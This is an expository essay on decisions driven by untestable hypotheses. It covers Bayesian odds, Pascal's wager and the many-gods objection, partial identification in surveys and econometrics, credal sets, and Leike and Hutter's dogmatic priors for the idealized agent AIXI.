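# When untestable hypotheses dominate an agent's expected utility

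## Why some decisions rest on the prior alone

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it is uncertain about the world. The agent gives each possibility a probability and assigns a number, the utility, to how good each available act would turn out under that possibility. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding possibility, and the agent takes the act with the highest sum. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in rain and −1 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. Leaving it at home has a utility of −4 in rain and 0 in sunshine, which gives an expected utility of −1.2, so the agent carries the umbrella.

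Forecasters base a 30% chance of rain on evidence, and an agent that starts with a bad estimate will usually improve it as evidence comes in. Some hypotheses, however, have a rival that predicts exactly the same observations. No evidence can favor one over the other, so the agent has to rely on the probabilities it started with. If different acts are best under the two hypotheses, and the utilities are large, those starting probabilities can determine what the agent does, however much evidence it gathers.

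### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability an agent gives a hypothesis before some piece of evidence is its prior; the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use in odds, that is, as a comparison of two hypotheses:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) gives the example of an HIV blood test that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or 19.8. If one in ten people in the patient's group has the virus, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 19.8 to 9, and the probability of infection rises to 69%. If one in a thousand has it, the same result raises the probability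 only to 2%.

Evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, so two people who agree on the likelihoods but disagree after seeing the evidence must have started with different priors. In ordinary cases the difference in priors soon stops mattering, because the likelihood ratios from successive observations multiply. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and 100 tosses give 72 heads. The likelihood ratio for "fair" against "weighted" is about 0.000056. Someone who initially thought "fair" 100 times as plausible as "weighted" would now think it about 0.006 times as plausible. Statisticians say that the evidence has washed out the prior. Convergence theorems show that, given enough data, this very probably happens as long as the prior of the true hypothesis was not too close to zero.

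Those theorems apply only to rival hypotheses that make different predictions. If two hypotheses make the same predictions, every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of evidence changes the odds between them.

### Hypotheses that predict the same things

Huemer gives the textbook case in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*. On one hypothesis, I am a normal person living in the early twenty-first century. On the other, I am a brain in a vat, and scientists are stimulating me to produce a perfect simulation of that life. Anything I see, hear or measure is equally probable on both hypotheses. Huemer thinks it would be irrational "to the point of insanity" to believe in the vat, and he concludes that the reason for rejecting it must lie in the prior rather than in the observations.

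A critic might object that the evidence is "I see a table" rather than "I have an experience as of a table". A brain in a vat never sees a table, so the hypotheses would then differ in their predictions. Huemer grants that this depends on what one counts as basic evidence, and offers a replacement example. Water might be a compound of sodium and uranium, where burning hydrogen in oxygen transmutes the two gases into those metals and electrolysis transmutes them back. A chemist who ran both experiments would get the familiar results whether or not this was true. The objection also does not help much with choosing an act, because an agent has to choose based on what it can tell apart, and it cannot tell seeing a table from seeming to see one.

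A hypothesis is *untestable* if some rival predicts exactly the same observations whatever the agent does, but the agent's acts would be worth different amounts under the two. The relation is symmetric, so if the vat hypothesis is untestable against the ordinary one, the ordinary one is also untestable against it. People usually call only the stranger hypothesis untestable, which is harmless as long as nobody infers that the ordinary one is more probable because of what we have observed.

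Huemer also has a useful way of putting the difference between slow learning and no learning. Write *p* for the prior of a hypothesis and *L* for the likelihood ratio in its favour against its negation. The posterior is then

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

For any positive *L*, every posterior between 0 and 1 can be reached from some prior. So after any finite body of evidence, two coherent people can still be as far apart as you like. Convergence theorems don't rule this out, because they fix two priors and let evidence accumulate until the posteriors come together, whereas at any actual moment the evidence is fixed and the priors can vary. With an ordinary hypothesis, later data could still move a stubborn person, but when *L* is always 1, the formula reduces to *p* and the posterior equals the prior whatever data arrive.

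The odds between the two hypotheses stay fixed, though the probability of each can change. Suppose an agent gives 60% to one hypothesis, 0.6% to its untestable rival and the remaining 39.4% to a third theory, which an experiment then refutes. The first two rise to about 99% and 1%, but their ratio stays 100 to 1.

There can still be good reasons to prefer one prior to another. Physicists and philosophers argue about interpretations of quantum theory largely on conceptual grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic treats such plausibility arguments as a proper part of science. But these arguments seldom settle a question, and careful people who consider them still assign different probabilities.

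### A worked example

Let T be an ordinary hypothesis and U an untestable one. The two fit all possible data equally well, and for simplicity suppose that one of them is true. The agent can do *a* or *b*, with these utilities:

| | T is true | U is true |
|---|---|---|
| Act *a* | 10 | 0 |
| Act *b* | 0 | 1,000 |

The *stakes* of a hypothesis are the difference in utility between the two acts if that hypothesis is true. They are 10 under T and 1,000 under U. If the agent's credence in U (its degree of belief, as a probability) is *u*, the expected utility of *a* is 10(1 − *u*) and that of *b* is 1,000*u*. These are equal at the *break-even credence*, *u* = 10/1,010, or about 0.99%. In general, when a different act is better under each hypothesis, the break-even credence in U is the stakes under T divided by the sum of both stakes.

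An agent with a prior of 0.5% for U gets an expected utility of 9.95 from *a* and 5 from *b*, so it chooses *a*. An agent with a prior of 2% gets 9.8 from *a* and 20 from *b*, so it chooses *b*. Because U is untestable, no matter how many experimental results they share, neither agent will change its probability for U, and each will still think the other is making a mistake.

In the example, the utilities must depend on something the agent does not observe, or observes only after its last relevant choice. Otherwise, an agent that did *b* and noticed a gain of 1,000 would learn that U is true. A utility function can depend on facts the agent will never check, just as people care about what happens after their deaths, the inner lives of animals, and whether a friend's affection is sincere.

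A *prior-dominated decision* is a choice that would flip under another reasonable prior over hypotheses that evidence cannot separate. Whether the choice between *a* and *b* is one depends on which priors are reasonable. If good arguments keep *u* between 0.5% and 2%, the choice is prior-dominated. If they keep *u* below 0.1%, every reasonable agent does *a*, and U can be ignored. If they keep it above 5%, every reasonable agent does *b*, so the choice is not prior-dominated even though an untestable hypothesis determines it. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which priors are reasonable, and one way to handle this is to have the agent hold a set of priors instead of a single one.

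The break-even credence falls as the stakes under U rise. At stakes of a million it is about one in 100,000, and few people could credibly say whether their credence in some odd metaphysical hypothesis is above or below that. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger exploits this by promising rewards large enough to outweigh any doubt about him.

### Untestable, improbable, high in stakes

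Discussions of such cases tend to run three properties together, probably because the famous examples have all of them. They come apart easily.

Improbability, untestability and high stakes can occur separately. The hypothesis that the patient from the low-risk group has HIV is improbable, at one in a thousand, and the stakes are high. But it is entirely testable, and the sensible response to a first positive result is a second, more accurate test. Precognition is also improbable but testable. Huemer discusses nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, eight of which gave statistically significant evidence for precognition, and reports that he still thought the theory false. His prior was low enough to make chance the better explanation. A long run of clean replications would have to raise his credence in precognition, whereas no such evidence could change his credence that he is a brain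 in a vat. The hypothesis that I am not a brain in a vat is untestable and, most people think, nearly certain. The choice among interpretations of quantum theory that agree on every measurement is untestable too, but it has no stakes for an engineer designing a transistor, who builds the same device whichever is true.

Low probability, high stakes and untestability call for different responses. Low probability alone calls for a calculation, while high stakes call for care and, if possible, more information. Only untestability prevents the agent from finding out whether the hypothesis is true.

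"Untestable" is itself used loosely, and covers at least the following:

- Untestable in principle. No observation by anyone would bear on the matter. The perfect simulation is like this by stipulation.
- Untestable with the means available. The hypotheses predict different observations, but the agent cannot make them, or not before it has to act. Competing guesses about the far side of the Moon were in this position until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959.
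- Untested. Some act open to the agent would test the hypothesis, and the agent's own policy never includes that act. A patient who avoids clinics can stay at the same credence for life.

The definition above covers the first two because it includes the clause "whatever the agent can do". They are equivalent for an agent that must choose tonight, although a designer can sometimes fix the second with a better instrument or a later deadline. The probability of an *untested hypothesis* also never changes, but only because of how the agent behaves. For example, someone who gives in to every threat never learns which were bluffs.

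### When an untestable hypothesis does no harm

Untestable hypotheses are easy to invent in large numbers. Most of them should not affect what anyone does, for two main reasons.

An untestable hypothesis U has no bearing on a choice, at any credence short of certainty, if it yields the same utility whichever act the agent chooses. Suppose U yields 1,000 for either *a* or *b*, and that if U is false, *a* yields 10 and *b* yields nothing. If the agent's credence in U is *u*, the expected utility of *b* is 1,000*u* and that of *a* is 10(1 − *u*) + 1,000*u*. The difference is 10(1 − *u*), so the agent chooses *a* unless it is certain of U.

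The other is cancellation. Suppose a third hypothesis, U′, also fits all the data but reverses U's payoffs, so that *a* yields 1,000 and *b* yields nothing. If the agent gives U and U′ 2% each and T the remaining 96%, then *a* has an expected utility of 29.6 and *b* of 20. U and U′ together add 20 to each option, so the difference between them comes from T. A natural reply to an untestable hypothesis is therefore that for every story in which *b* brings a fortune, there is another in which it forfeits one, so both can be ignored.

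A mirror image cancels its original only if it has the same prior. With U at 2% and U′ at 0.5%, the expected utility is 14.75 for *a* and 20 for *b*, so U again determines the choice. If *t*, *u* and *u′* are the three probabilities, the agent does *a* only if *u* − *u′* is less than *t*/100, which is about one percentage point. If the large payoffs are a million instead of a thousand, this margin shrinks a thousandfold, and 2% against 1.99% is enough to make the agent choose *b*. Data cannot settle the matter, because U and U′ are untestable against each other and their odds never change. The claim that they cancel is therefore also a claim about the prior, and when the payoffs are large it requires the two probabilities to be almost equal.

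The oldest such dispute is over Pascal's wager. In the *Pensées*, published after his death in 1662, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that reason cannot determine whether God exists, that everyone must still live either as a believer or as a nonbeliever, and that one should live as a believer. The believer gains an infinitely happy life if God exists and loses something finite if not. The passage contains at least three arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, but this is the one known as the wager. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine finds it intriguing because most versions of it don't assess the evidence for or against God. In the worked example, the wager corresponds to infinite stakes under U. The break-even credence is then zero, so any positive prior favours *b*.

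Denis Diderot replied to Pascal in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. This became the many-gods objection, which holds that if the argument works for Pascal's God, it works for every other god who rewards his own followers, and one cannot follow them all. Some defenders answer that the major religions may worship the same God, or that a generic theism would be enough to earn the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* give two rejoinders. The infinite reward could come from a machine that gives infinite pleasure whatever one believes. Or a god might punish those who wager for him and reward those who do not, like the "perverse master" that the philosopher Michael Martin described in 1983.

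The perverse master is U′, and the pleasure machine is the hypothesis under which the choice makes no difference. With finite utilities, the pleasure machine would drop out of the comparison. With infinite ones, any positive chance of it gives both belief and unbelief an infinite expectation, so simply comparing expectations no longer favours either. The perverse master makes each act a mix of infinite gains and losses, whose sum is undefined. These problems defeat Pascal's argument as he stated it, but they do not show that a believer and an unbeliever have equally good prospects.

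The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager needs the rival gods to have equal priors, and the wager's defenders deny that they do. Pascal himself told the unbeliever to look at the religions "in detail" and not to rest on the fact that there are many. Pasternack, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, discusses Jeff Jordan's appeal to tradition, which is roughly that a god whom generations have worshipped deserves more credence than one a philosopher invented for an argument. A critic can answer that a perverse god would have planted just such a tradition to mislead people. Even if so, this only restores the likelihood ratio to 1, and doesn't make a god with that motive as plausible beforehand as a god without it.

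Symmetry seems to justify equal priors for U and U′ if the agent could swap the labels on *a* and *b* without changing anything it knows, since it then has no ground for treating them differently. This is safer than the broader principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses of similar form the same probability. Keynes and Carnap tried to build a logic of induction on that principle, and most logicians now think they failed, because the plausibility of a hypothesis depends on its content as well as its form. The narrower condition holds for whether some invisible being prefers that I step off the kerb with my left foot or my right, but not obviously for whether God prefers worship to indifference. Anyone who claims that two hypotheses cancel therefore has to show that the condition holds in that case, which people who make the claim rarely do.

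### Decisions out of reach of partial evidence

In the cases so far, the prior has determined the decision because no evidence was available. *Conditionally inaccessible decisions* (Rédei and Jing, 2026) describes how the prior can also determine the decision when the agent learns something true and relevant. The agent has a prior *p* over a finite list of states. There is also an objective probability *p\** over the same states, which one can think of as long-run frequencies, and the objectively good act is the one with the higher expected utility under *p\**. The agent sorts the states into groups and learns the exact probability of each group under *p\**. It learns nothing about the relative probabilities within a group, so it divides the group's probability among the members in proportion to their prior probabilities. (This is Jeffrey conditioning, a generalisation of Bayes' rule.) The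 good decision is *conditionally inaccessible* for that prior if the agent fails to reach it under every grouping except the two trivial ones, which reveal all of *p\** or none of it.

In the preprint of their paper Rédei and Jing give an example with three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Agent's prior | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
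| Utility of the first act | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Utility of the second act | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The acts do equally badly in state 1, so which is better depends only on whether state 3 is more probable than state 2. State 3 is slightly more probable, so the first act is better, at −0.30 against −0.32. But an agent that learns any one of the three true probabilities prefers the second act. If it learns that state 1 has probability 0.31, it splits the other 0.69 between states 2 and 3 in its prior proportions, 18 to 1, and prefers the second act by a wide margin. If it learns instead that state 3 has probability 0.35, it gives most of the remainder to state 2 and again prefers the second act. If it learns that state 2 has probability 0.34, it divides the remaining 0.66 evenly between states 1 and 3, which puts state 3 at 0.33, close to the true 0.35 but still below state 2.

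Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026) prove in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* that this case is not unusual. In any finite space with at least three states, and for any prior that gives each state nonzero probability, there are uncountably many objective probability distributions *p\** for which some utilities make the good decision inaccessible. Such utilities exist exactly when the ratio of objective probability to prior is different for every state, which is true of almost every *p\**. If two states had the same ratio, the prior would already have them in the right proportion, and the agent could group them without loss.

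The theorem shows only that such utilities can be found, so it does not follow that most real decisions are like this. Rédei and Jing also give a case where every piece of partial evidence leads to the right act. Gyenis and colleagues show that if all the partial updates fail, the agent would have chosen wrongly from its raw prior as well, so the evidence does not make the choice worse. Rédei and Jing conclude that agents should be cautious about filling gaps by conditioning, but they do not treat the result as a case against expected utility. They would prefer rough knowledge of every state's probability to exact knowledge of some.

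In both settings, the evidence leaves some prior proportions unchanged. Within a group, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the members keep their prior proportions, just as T and U do. However, once Rédei and Jing's agent learns the probabilities of any two of the three states, it can work out the third and will choose correctly. The agent choosing between *a* and *b* has no further measurement to make.

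## The part of a prior that data never revise

Statisticians and economists often meet rival hypotheses that predict the same observations, usually because data are missing. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe identification problems as those that do not shrink as the sample grows. A quantity is *partially identified* if unlimited data and the analyst's assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

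### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a city council wants to know what share of residents would say yes to a new tram line. It approaches a random sample of them. 60% respond, and half of those say yes. Write *r* for the share who respond, *y* for the share of respondents who say yes, and *m* for the share of nonrespondents who would have said yes. The share of all residents who favour the tram is then

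*θ* = *ry* + (1 − *r*)*m* = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4*m* = 0.3 + 0.4*m*

The survey gives estimates of *r* and *y* but no information about *m*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So the true share lies anywhere from 30% to 70%, a range whose 40-point width equals the nonresponse rate. Approaching a million people instead of a thousand would make the estimates of *r* and *y* very precise, but it would not narrow the range, because 40% of the larger sample would not answer either.

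Nonresponse on this scale is common. Dominitz and Manski report that 67.1% of households responded to the main US labour force survey in July 2025, down from nearly 90% a decade earlier. They also report that US election polls often get responses from fewer than 2% of the people approached. At a 2% response rate, the same arithmetic leaves a range 98 points wide. Pollsters usually reweight the answers they have or fill in the missing ones. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) calls these methods "useless" for a pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents.

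To narrow the range, the council needs a different kind of data or an assumption. It could send interviewers to the homes of people who did not answer, or it could assume that answers are missing at random, so that nonrespondents have the same views as respondents, which gives exactly 50%. A weaker assumption is that the two groups differ by at most 10 points, which gives 46% to 54%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

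### Splitting the prior in two

Econometricians use three terms for the parts of such a problem:

- The *reduced-form parameter*, *φ*, is what unlimited data would reveal. Here it is the pair (*r*, *y*).
- The *structural parameter*, *θ*, is what the decision depends on. Here it is the share of all residents who favour the tram.
- The *identified set* is the range of values of *θ* that are compatible with a given *φ*. Here it is 30% to 70%.

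An agent's prior over both parameters can always be written as a product:

p(*φ*, *θ*) = p(*φ*) × p(*θ* | *φ*)

The first factor is the prior for what the data can reveal. The second is a *conditional prior*, which spreads probability over the identified set for each possible *φ*. Now let the data *D* come in. Their probability depends only on *φ*, so Bayes' rule gives

p(*φ*, *θ* | *D*) = [p(*D* | *φ*) p(*φ*) / p(*D*)] × p(*θ* | *φ*) = p(*φ* | *D*) × p(*θ* | *φ*)

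The data change only the first factor. If the council approaches 1,000 people and gets 300 yeses, 300 noes and 400 silences, the likelihood is proportional to (*ry*)³⁰⁰ × (*r*(1 − *y*))³⁰⁰ × (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰. The unknown *m* does not appear in it, and would not appear even if the council approached more people. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this observation to work by Joseph Kadane in 1974. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the two factors the revisable and the unrevisable part of the prior.

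Florens and Simoni (2021) emphasise in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that the agent's overall probability for *θ* can still change. Suppose an analyst assumes from the start that nonrespondents resemble respondents, but has no idea what either group thinks of a proposed tram. If the survey shows that about half of the respondents favour it, she becomes confident that about half of the nonrespondents do too. Her conclusion about the nonrespondents depends on her initial assumption, which the survey did not test.

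### Confidence that comes from the prior

Suppose one analyst expects about 60% of the nonrespondents to favour the tram and another expects about 40%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. With an unlimited sample, the first estimates that 54% of all residents favour it and the second estimates 46%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The first is then about 98% sure that a majority of residents favour the tram, and the second is equally sure that a majority do not.

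With only 1,000 people approached, each analyst would have been about 96% sure. The extra data make both analysts more confident and move their conclusions further apart, because the data remove the sampling error in *r* and *y* but don't resolve the disagreement about *m*. If both priors are reasonable and the council should build the tram only when most residents want it, its decision is prior-dominated.

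Several priors could count as neutral. Suppose the council approached all of the city's million residents and 400,000 did not answer. If the analyst treats every value of *m* as equally likely, the 95% interval for the overall share runs from 31% to 69%. If the analyst instead treats each silent resident as equally likely to favour or oppose the tram, independently of the others, the interval runs from 49.9% to 50.1%, because 400,000 coin tosses almost always come out very close to half heads. Both priors treat yes and no alike, but the first leaves the analyst far less certain of the overall share. Giacomini and Kitagawa describe a similar problem in macroeconomics, where most researchers put a supposedly uninformative prior on the part of their model that data cannot revise. The economists Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton have warned that this can make results look more informative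 than they are.

In ordinary problems with large samples, a Bayesian 95% interval, which has a posterior probability of 95%, coincides with a frequentist one, which comes from a method that captures the truth in 95% of repeated samples. Moon and Schorfheide showed that the two differ under partial identification. The frequentist method must capture the truth at that rate wherever it lies in the identified set, including at the ends, so its interval extends slightly beyond the set. The Bayesian interval can lie strictly inside the set. The first analyst's, for example, runs from 50% to 58%, a fifth of the identified set. The published version of Moon and Schorfheide's paper, *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012), recommends reporting the estimated identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any Bayesian interval.

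Some statisticians don't see the prior's lasting influence as a defect. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) treats it as reasonable to use the data to find the region and the prior to weight the values within it, and places the statistician Paul Gustafson's work on nonidentified models in the same tradition. In a 2005 paper, as Florens and Simoni summarise it, Gustafson proposed expanding such a model instead of contracting it until the data identify all its parameters. In the tram survey, this would mean keeping *m* in the model, with a prior for how far nonrespondents differ from respondents, instead of assuming that answers are missing at random. That seems better when the analyst can base the prior on something, such as earlier surveys, but it doesn't help two analysts who have no such records and start from different guesses.

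The problem is also smaller when the identified set is narrow. Read and Zhu (2026), in *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, say that concerns about the unrevisable prior then tend to be negligible. For a decision, though, the set's location matters more than its width. The council knows it has a majority if the identified set runs from 52% to 70%, but not if it runs from 49.9% to 50.1%.

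### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Two classic results describe how a prior's influence fades as evidence accumulates. The first, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949, concerns a single agent. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on a parameter, and different values of the parameter give different distributions. Then the agent's posterior will concentrate on the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the prior gave probability zero.

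The tram survey fails the condition that different values give different distributions. Florens and Simoni show that without this condition, an agent's expectation of any quantity with a finite mean still converges as data accumulate, but to the expectation the agent would have after seeing infinitely many observations. This limit equals the true value only if infinitely many observations would determine the quantity, so an agent's credence can converge without getting any closer to the truth. In the survey, infinitely many observations would determine *r* and *y* but not *m*. The first analyst's expectation of *m* stays at 60% and the second's at 40%.

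David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the second result in 1962. It concerns two agents who watch the same stream of observations. If the second agent gives positive probability to every event in the stream that the first does, then the first can be certain that their forecasts of the stream's whole future will become arbitrarily close as they keep watching.

The two tram analysts satisfy this condition. If they also share a prior for *r* and *y*, they agree from the start on how many of the next thousand people will respond and what the respondents will say. But the theorem covers only forecasts of observations, and no observation in the survey reveals what the nonrespondents think, so the analysts can keep disagreeing about the tram.

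### Using every conditional prior at once

If no conditional prior is credible, an agent can decline to choose one. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the reduced-form parameter, since data will eventually outweigh it, and combine it with every conditional prior that gives probability 1 to the identified set. The agent then holds a *set of priors*, also called a credal set, instead of a single prior. Applying Bayes' rule to each one produces a set of posteriors.

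A statement about *θ* then has a lowest and a highest posterior probability:

- lowest probability = the posterior probability that the whole identified set agrees with the statement
- highest probability = the posterior probability that at least part of the identified set agrees with it

To see why, suppose someone chooses the conditional prior to make the statement as improbable as possible. Whenever the identified set includes a value that contradicts the statement, they can put all the probability on that value. They fail only when every value in the set agrees with the statement.

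With 1,000 people approached in the tram survey, the lower end of the identified set is about 30%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The probability that more than 28% of residents favour the tram is therefore at least 92%, whatever one believes about the nonrespondents, but the probability that a majority favour it can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1. The posterior mean of *θ* ranges from about 30% to about 70%. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under mild conditions, such a range converges to the true identified set if that set has no gaps.

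Giacomini and Kitagawa then tried the method on a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Economists often identify such models by assuming only the signs of some effects, for instance that a rise in interest rates does not raise prices. The intervals with at least 90% posterior probability under every conditional prior all included zero. With sign assumptions alone, the standard Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior. Read and Zhu, however, found that conclusions were broadly the same under every conditional prior in a model of the oil market with many more restrictions, including some on what happened in particular historical episodes. How much the unrevisable prior matters therefore has to be checked for each model. Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose a measure of how much precision a single prior adds.

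Allowing every conditional prior can be too cautious. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue in *Estimation under Ambiguity* that a single prior and complete ambiguity are extremes that both often misrepresent what a researcher knows. One compromise is to give most of the weight to a favoured prior and allow any prior for the rest. If the first tram analyst gives 90% weight to her own conditional prior and allows any conditional prior for the other 10%, her probability that a majority favour the tram ranges from 88% to 98%. That may be enough for the council to act on, but no survey result will change the 90% weight either.

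A set of priors does not by itself determine which act to take. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) combines Giacomini and Kitagawa's set with a regret rule, and other authors use worst-case or unanimity rules.

### Updating a set of priors

If every prior in the set gives the data the same probability, the agent can't learn which ones deserve more weight by putting a second prior over them and updating it. As Lim (2026) points out in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, the data leave those weights unchanged as well.

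Lim mainly discusses a different difficulty, which arises when an agent judges acts by their worst case over the set. In his example, a policy has been tried in one population and might be extended to another. Its average effect in the first is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the second is within 1 of that. Extending the policy is worth its effect there, and rejecting it is worth 0. The agent will see a good or bad study result, which indicates the correct sign of the effect with some probability, say 90%.

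Suppose first that the agent allows every conditional prior. Before the study, the worst expected value of extending the policy is −1, the average of −3 and 1. After a bad result the worst expected value is −2.6, and after a good one it is 0.6. The two results are equally likely, so these two values also average −1.

Now suppose the agent also requires the expected effect in the second population to be zero. If the expected effect there is *t* when the first population's effect is 2, it must then be −*t* when the first population's effect is −2, with *t* between 1 and 3. Before the study, extending the policy has an expected value of 0 under every prior in the set. After a bad result, the worst case is *t* = 3, which gives an expected value of −2.4. After a good result, it is *t* = 1, which gives 0.8. These average −0.8, so the agent knows in advance that the study will on average lower its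 valuation of the policy. This happens because the agent assumes *t* = 3 after one result and *t* = 1 after the other, although no prior in the set has both values.

Lim calls the first kind of set *partially identified ambiguity*. Every prior in it agrees on the reduced-form parameter, and the agent can choose the conditional prior for each value of that parameter separately. He proves that, among sets whose members all make the same predictions about the data, these are the only ones for which the mismatch never arises. He concludes that an agent should apply a worst-case rule after seeing data only if its set has this form. The condition permits fairly narrow sets, such as the first tram analyst's 90% compromise. It rules out restrictions that tie together beliefs about different identified sets, as the zero-average assumption does.

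### Where the analogy breaks down

The same split of the prior applies to an ordinary hypothesis T and its untestable rival U. The reduced-form parameter is whatever determines their shared predictions, the identified set is {T, U}, and the conditional prior is the odds between them. The split also applies to an agent wondering how many others, whom it will never observe, reason as it does. In the earlier choice between *a* and *b*, if an agent allows every conditional prior, its expected utility ranges from 0 to 10 for *a* and from 0 to 1,000 for *b*. Some priors favour *a* and others favour *b*, as in the example of the council and its tram.

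However, the council is better placed than someone wondering whether they live in a simulation. The nonrespondents' views are untestable only with the means it has used so far, and it could still send interviewers. It may also have a track record to learn from, while none exists for the simulation hypothesis. After an election, for example, pollsters can check the answers they collected against the count.

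Partial identification can also show that a model is wrong. If the council had assumed that at most a quarter of residents could favour the tram, the survey would have contradicted that assumption, since 30% of the sample said yes, and the identified set would have been empty. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) uses the posterior probability of an empty set as a diagnostic for a wrong model. But if a simulator could produce any experience, the hypothesis that one exists fits every observation, so a set that includes that hypothesis can never be empty.

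The most important difference is the source of the possibilities. In the survey they follow from arithmetic, because a share must lie between 0 and 1, so the range cannot extend beyond 30% to 70%. With untestable hypotheses, someone has to list the possibilities. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory requires the agent to specify the possible states in advance, and that abstract theory has treated this specification as entirely subjective, even though the chosen act can vary markedly with it. Suppose a designer adds a third hypothesis to T and U, under which *b* has a utility of minus a million. If every conditional prior is allowed, the lowest expected utility of *b* drops from 0 to minus a million. Another designer could add a hypothesis that does the same to *a*. Neither addition changes any prediction, so no evidence can help the designers choose between the lists.

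One proposed prior includes every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used such a universal prior in their 2007 definition of machine intelligence. Dominitz and Manski object that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, where the argument for it is that simpler models often predict new data better. That argument cannot favour T over U, because T and U make the same predictions.

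## Threats an agent never tests

In the tram survey, the data left part of the prior unchanged because some residents did not answer. An agent can cause the same problem itself by never taking the action whose result would change its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how severe this problem can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000 that maximizes expected reward perfectly, and found priors that make it follow almost any policy, including very bad ones.

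### AIXI and the universal prior

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total rescaled to run from 0 (no further reward) to 1 (maximum reward at every step).

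AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a *universal prior*, which gives positive weight to every computable environment (roughly, every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate). The usual version gives an environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

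The weighted average of all these environments is called a *mixture*. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step and follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture. It therefore considers both what it would learn from an action and how much reward it would receive. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

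The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction. A program in one language will run in another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no such guarantee for AIXI's choice of actions.

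### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy *π* and any small positive number *ε*, there is a universal prior under which *π*'s next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed *π* so far and an ordinary universal mixture puts the value of continuing with *π* above *ε*. They call such a prior a *dogmatic prior*.

1. **Build the threat.** Define an environment that gives the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture as long as every action agrees with *π*. From the first action that does not, it pays 0 for ever. A program can compute *π* and approximate the mixture, so the threat is one of the environments that a universal prior covers.

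2. **Change the weights.** Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on the threat and *ε*/2 on the ordinary mixture. Every environment keeps at least *ε*/2 of its old weight, so the new prior is still universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter's definition allows, and only their ratio matters.

3. **Update on the evidence.** Suppose the agent has followed *π*, and the ordinary mixture gave probability *P* to everything it has seen. The threat gave the same probability, so

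   posterior of the threat = (1/2 × *P*) / (1/2 × *P* + *ε*/2 × *P*) = 1/(1 + *ε*)

   *P* cancels, so the posterior is the same after one step as after a billion.

4. **Compare the actions.** Continuing with *π* has the same value, *v*, under the threat and under the ordinary mixture. Any other action has a value of 0 under the threat and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its overall value is at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), which is less than *ε*. If *v* is greater than *ε*, following *π* is strictly better.

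With *ε* = 0.1, the posterior of the threat stays at 1/1.1, or about 91%, and deviating from *π* is worth at most about 0.091. The agent therefore obeys whenever *π* is worth more than 0.1. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 0.2 every time, the right one would give 1, and *π* is to keep pulling the left. After a million pulls, the agent is still 91% sure that touching the right lever would end all reward, so it keeps pulling the left.

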